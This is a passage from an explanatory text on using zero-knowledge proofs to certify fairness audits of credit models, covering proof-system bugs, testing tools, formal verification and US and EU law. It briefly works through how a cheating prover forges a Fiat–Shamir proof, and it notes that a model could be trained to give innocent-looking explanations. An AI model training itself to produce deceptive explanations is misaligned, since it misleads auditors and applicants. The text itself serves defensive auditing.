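Most recorded errors are of this kind. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 reported flaws in software for SNARKs, the short proofs that most applications use. Of these, 124 let a provider prove something false, 14 blocked valid proofs, and three leaked secrets. Missing or insufficient constraints accounted for 95 of the 141. The security firm Veridise, which sells audits and testing tools, reports in *Breakdown of 100 security audits* that the zero-knowledge projects it audited were twice as likely as its other projects to have a critical issue. It rated about 90% of the missing-constraint problems as critical or high-severity.

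These figures come largely from blockchain software, so they don't give an error rate for model audits, but the same danger exists there. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) examines ezkl and zkml, two tools that turn a trained model into constraints. Both add range checks like the one missing from the example. Some of these checks are redundant and slow the proof down, so developers have a reason to remove them, but removing a necessary one would make the proof accept models that nobody intended.

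Outside reviews help, but a flaw can survive several of them. On 29 May 2026, Taylor Hornby found one in Orchard, the part of the cryptocurrency Zcash that hides payments. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) explains that it could have let someone create unlimited counterfeit coins. OSV's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-54496* (2026), attributes the flaw to one missing constraint and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to the security firm BlockSec (2026), multiple audits missed it over more than four years before an AI-assisted review found it. Developers had fixed it by 2 June.

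Nobody can prove cryptographically whether anyone used the flaw, because the proofs hide the payments. A flaw in fairness-audit software would leave the same doubt about every certificate that relied on it, but the auditor would have a remedy that Zcash lacked, which is to have the lender prove the same statement about the same audit set again with corrected software. An honest lender can do this because it still has the weights and the random string behind com, while a lender that forged the first proof can't. The audit's rules should therefore require the lender to keep the committed files for as long as anyone might dispute a decision.

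### Predictable challenges and faulty setups

In the textbook proof near the start, the auditor tossed a coin after the provider sent its first message. A published certificate has to convince people who weren't there, so the provider's software hashes everything sent so far and uses the result as the coin toss. This method, called the Fiat–Shamir transform, is safe only if the hash covers every value that the later checks depend on.

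A cheating provider that knew the coin would land on tails could work backwards. It would pick the answer 21, calculate that 5^21 leaves a remainder of 14, and look for a first message that also leaves 14 when multiplied by 8. That message is 19, the same one the honest provider sent, and the cheating provider can find it without knowing w.

OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports a related error in six proof systems. Each left some values out of the hash, so a dishonest prover could learn the challenge first and then choose those values to fit it. The researchers could produce proofs of impossible statements that passed verification, including that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. All six teams have since fixed the error with one or two lines of code, though one took about four months.

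OtterSec partly attributes the repetition to academic papers, which usually describe the version with a live auditor and leave the hashing to programmers. In large systems built in layers, the developers of each layer can also assume that another layer includes a value in the hash. For a fairness certificate, com, the audit set and the pass mark must all enter the hash before the first challenge, and an auditor should ask to see where that happens.

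Proof systems with a trusted setup add another risk, because anyone who keeps the setup's secret can forge proofs. A mistake in the setup can also allow forgery. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes two live services that were exploited in 2026, the first such cases known to zkSecurity. The developers of both had skipped the last step of the setup. This left two values equal when they should have been independent, so anyone could forge a proof. Well-meaning hackers moved about $1.5 million out of one service to protect it, while a thief emptied the other, which held about $5,000.

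zkSecurity, itself an auditing firm, admits that the mistake could have happened to one of its own clients, since the deployed setup often lies outside the scope of a review. It now insists on checking it. An auditor of the lender should do likewise and compare the verification key in use, the public data against which people check the proofs, with the one that the recorded setup produced.

### What testing tools find

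Automatic tools can search for these errors, with mixed success. In *SoK*, Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on real flaws in programs written in Circom, a common language for constraints. Together, the tools caught 32 of 70 flaws (45.7%) when the researchers isolated the faulty code. In complete projects they caught 11 of 56 (19.6%) and often missed flaws because they ran out of time or crashed. They found none of the six design flaws, even in isolated code. A clean report from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that a fairness audit's software is sound.

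More aggressive tests simulate a dishonest provider. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one that gives the software false intermediate values and checks whether it accepts them. The test found 13 bugs in four toolchains, the programs that turn a developer's code into constraints, and seven of those bugs could allow a false statement to be accepted. A toolchain bug can therefore break a correctly written fairness program.

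*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) found 14 previously unknown flaws in zero-knowledge virtual machines, all of which the maintainers confirmed and fixed. These machines can prove the execution of almost any ordinary program, so a lender could use one to avoid writing constraints by hand. However, the lender would then depend on a much larger set of constraints written by someone else.

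### What machine-checked proofs cover

Mathematicians and programmers can also prove that software has no flaw of a certain kind, and have a computer check every step. Kolozyan and colleagues separate three things that must hold before an auditor can rely on a verifier:

- the constraints allow only correct runs of the program;
- nobody can forge a proof for constraints that have no solution;
- the verifier's code carries out the checks that the theory prescribes.

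The provider's own software isn't on the list, because errors in it can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim. Most existing work covers the first item, usually one component at a time, and some of it assumes that other components provide what is needed. For instance, the proofs for the OpenVM system assume that the mechanism linking its parts works correctly.

The description that the computer checks can also differ from the code that runs. Some teams extract the description automatically and have to trust the extraction program. Others write it by hand and test it against the code. For the virtual machine Jolt, developers compared every entry in tables with up to 65,536 entries and tested larger tables at random. FlashProve's Lean proofs leave room for a similar mismatch.

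The theorem itself can be the wrong one. The count of approvals described earlier avoids division by checking, for θ = 1/5, that

5 × | c_a × N_b − c_b × N_a | ≤ N_a × N_b.

If the audit set contains no women, N_b and c_b are zero, and the condition becomes 0 ≤ 0, which is true. The program would therefore certify a lender on an audit set of men alone, even with a correct, computer-checked proof that it enforces this inequality. An auditor who drew the set would notice, but other omissions are harder to spot, so somebody who understands the audit has to read the theorem as well as the name of the tool that checked it.

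Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, makes the same point about mathematics. Lean code is real evidence, but if an AI wrote it, readers should first run some tests, and in many cases nobody has yet done this systematically. Song reports 696 machine-checked definitions and theorems with no unfinished proofs, but an auditor can learn more about what is left to test from the claims that the paper labels as assumed or open.

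### The law at the end of 2026

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring a certificate like the lender's, but it covers hiring and promotion, not loans. An employer may use an automated decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, though the law sets no pass mark. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool.

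The law requires an audit of the tool that the employer uses, so auditing one tool and using another would not comply. But neither the law nor the city's rules sets a technical test for whether two models are the same tool, or defines how much retraining makes a new one. The auditor normally works from historical data on the tool's use. A cryptographic commitment could identify the exact version behind the published figures.

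American lenders must follow Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The official commentary requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". A lender that used model B to refuse an applicant but took the reasons from model A would violate this requirement. But the regulation doesn't require a bias audit or proof that the lender used the same model.

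A valid proof of an explanation might not satisfy Regulation B either. LIME ranks inputs by how strongly they affect the score for inputs similar to the applicant's, so income can rank first for someone whose income was adequate and whose debts caused the refusal. The regulation's commentary lets lenders choose among methods for picking reasons, so a lender could commit to one that compares each of the applicant's factors with those of approved applicants, and prove that it followed that method instead. The proof also wouldn't rule out a model trained to give innocent-looking explanations.

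The EU AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, suitable data, automatic logs, human oversight and accuracy, but the Act sets no limit on the demographic parity gap. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to creditworthiness systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The Act's consolidated text will show whether the date has changed.

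Before putting a credit-scoring system on the market, the provider itself must assess whether the system meets these requirements; no outside body is required. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act ties the assessment to the system in use, but more loosely than a commitment does, since a commitment changes whenever any weight does.

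None of these three sets of rules mentions zero-knowledge proofs, and there is no known case of an authority accepting one in place of the audit, notice or assessment that the rules require. *ZKAP*, a proposal by the attorney Radoslavov on a European Commission website, would turn selected duties under the AI Act into equations that a regulator could check without seeing the model. The proposal is not an official position. It could work for a numerical limit, if a regulator set one, but it is hard to see what equation would show that a loan officer can oversee a system effectively.

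A lender can still use a proof as evidence. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, present such proofs as an input to a compliance decision that somebody else has to make.

### Whether proofs could replace fuller access

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising work by Garg and colleagues, says that cryptography can give stronger guarantees than third-party auditing. Its example is American health insurance, where the law allows premiums to depend only on location, age, tobacco use, the type of plan and whether it covers dependants. A proof that a model reads only those five inputs would be better evidence than an auditor's word, which an outsider can't check.

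One objection is that companies could use such proofs to keep inspectors out, telling a regulator that asked for the weights that it already had a certificate. The objection has some force, because proposals like Radoslavov's aim to make access to models unnecessary. A proof establishes only the property it was written to check. In the insurance example, an inspector with access to the model and its data might discover that the model uses location to single out neighbourhoods where one ethnic group lives, even though the proof about the five inputs is valid. Uddin and colleagues found the special code that distorted their mortgage audit because they could examine the data.

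The best reply is that an inspector's access alone doesn't prevent the lender from switching models. If the lender also opens its commitment to the inspector in confidence, the inspector can confirm that the inspected weights belong to the certified model. If decisions made after the visit come with proofs, the inspector's findings apply to those decisions too. When a company would never grant access, a proof also gives an auditor much more than they could learn by querying the model.

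The dispute therefore depends on whether a regulator could have had access anyway, and in Europe it often can. Article 74 of the AI Act entitles market surveillance authorities to the documentation and the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems, where they need them for their work. They can also demand the source code if they need it to judge whether a system complies and other checks have proved insufficient. A provider that argued its proof was sufficient would be asking the authority to give up a power it already has. The rules of an audit can exclude that argument in advance by requiring a statement on the certificate that it doesn't limit anyone's right to inspect the system, and by obliging the lender to open its commitment to any authority with that right.
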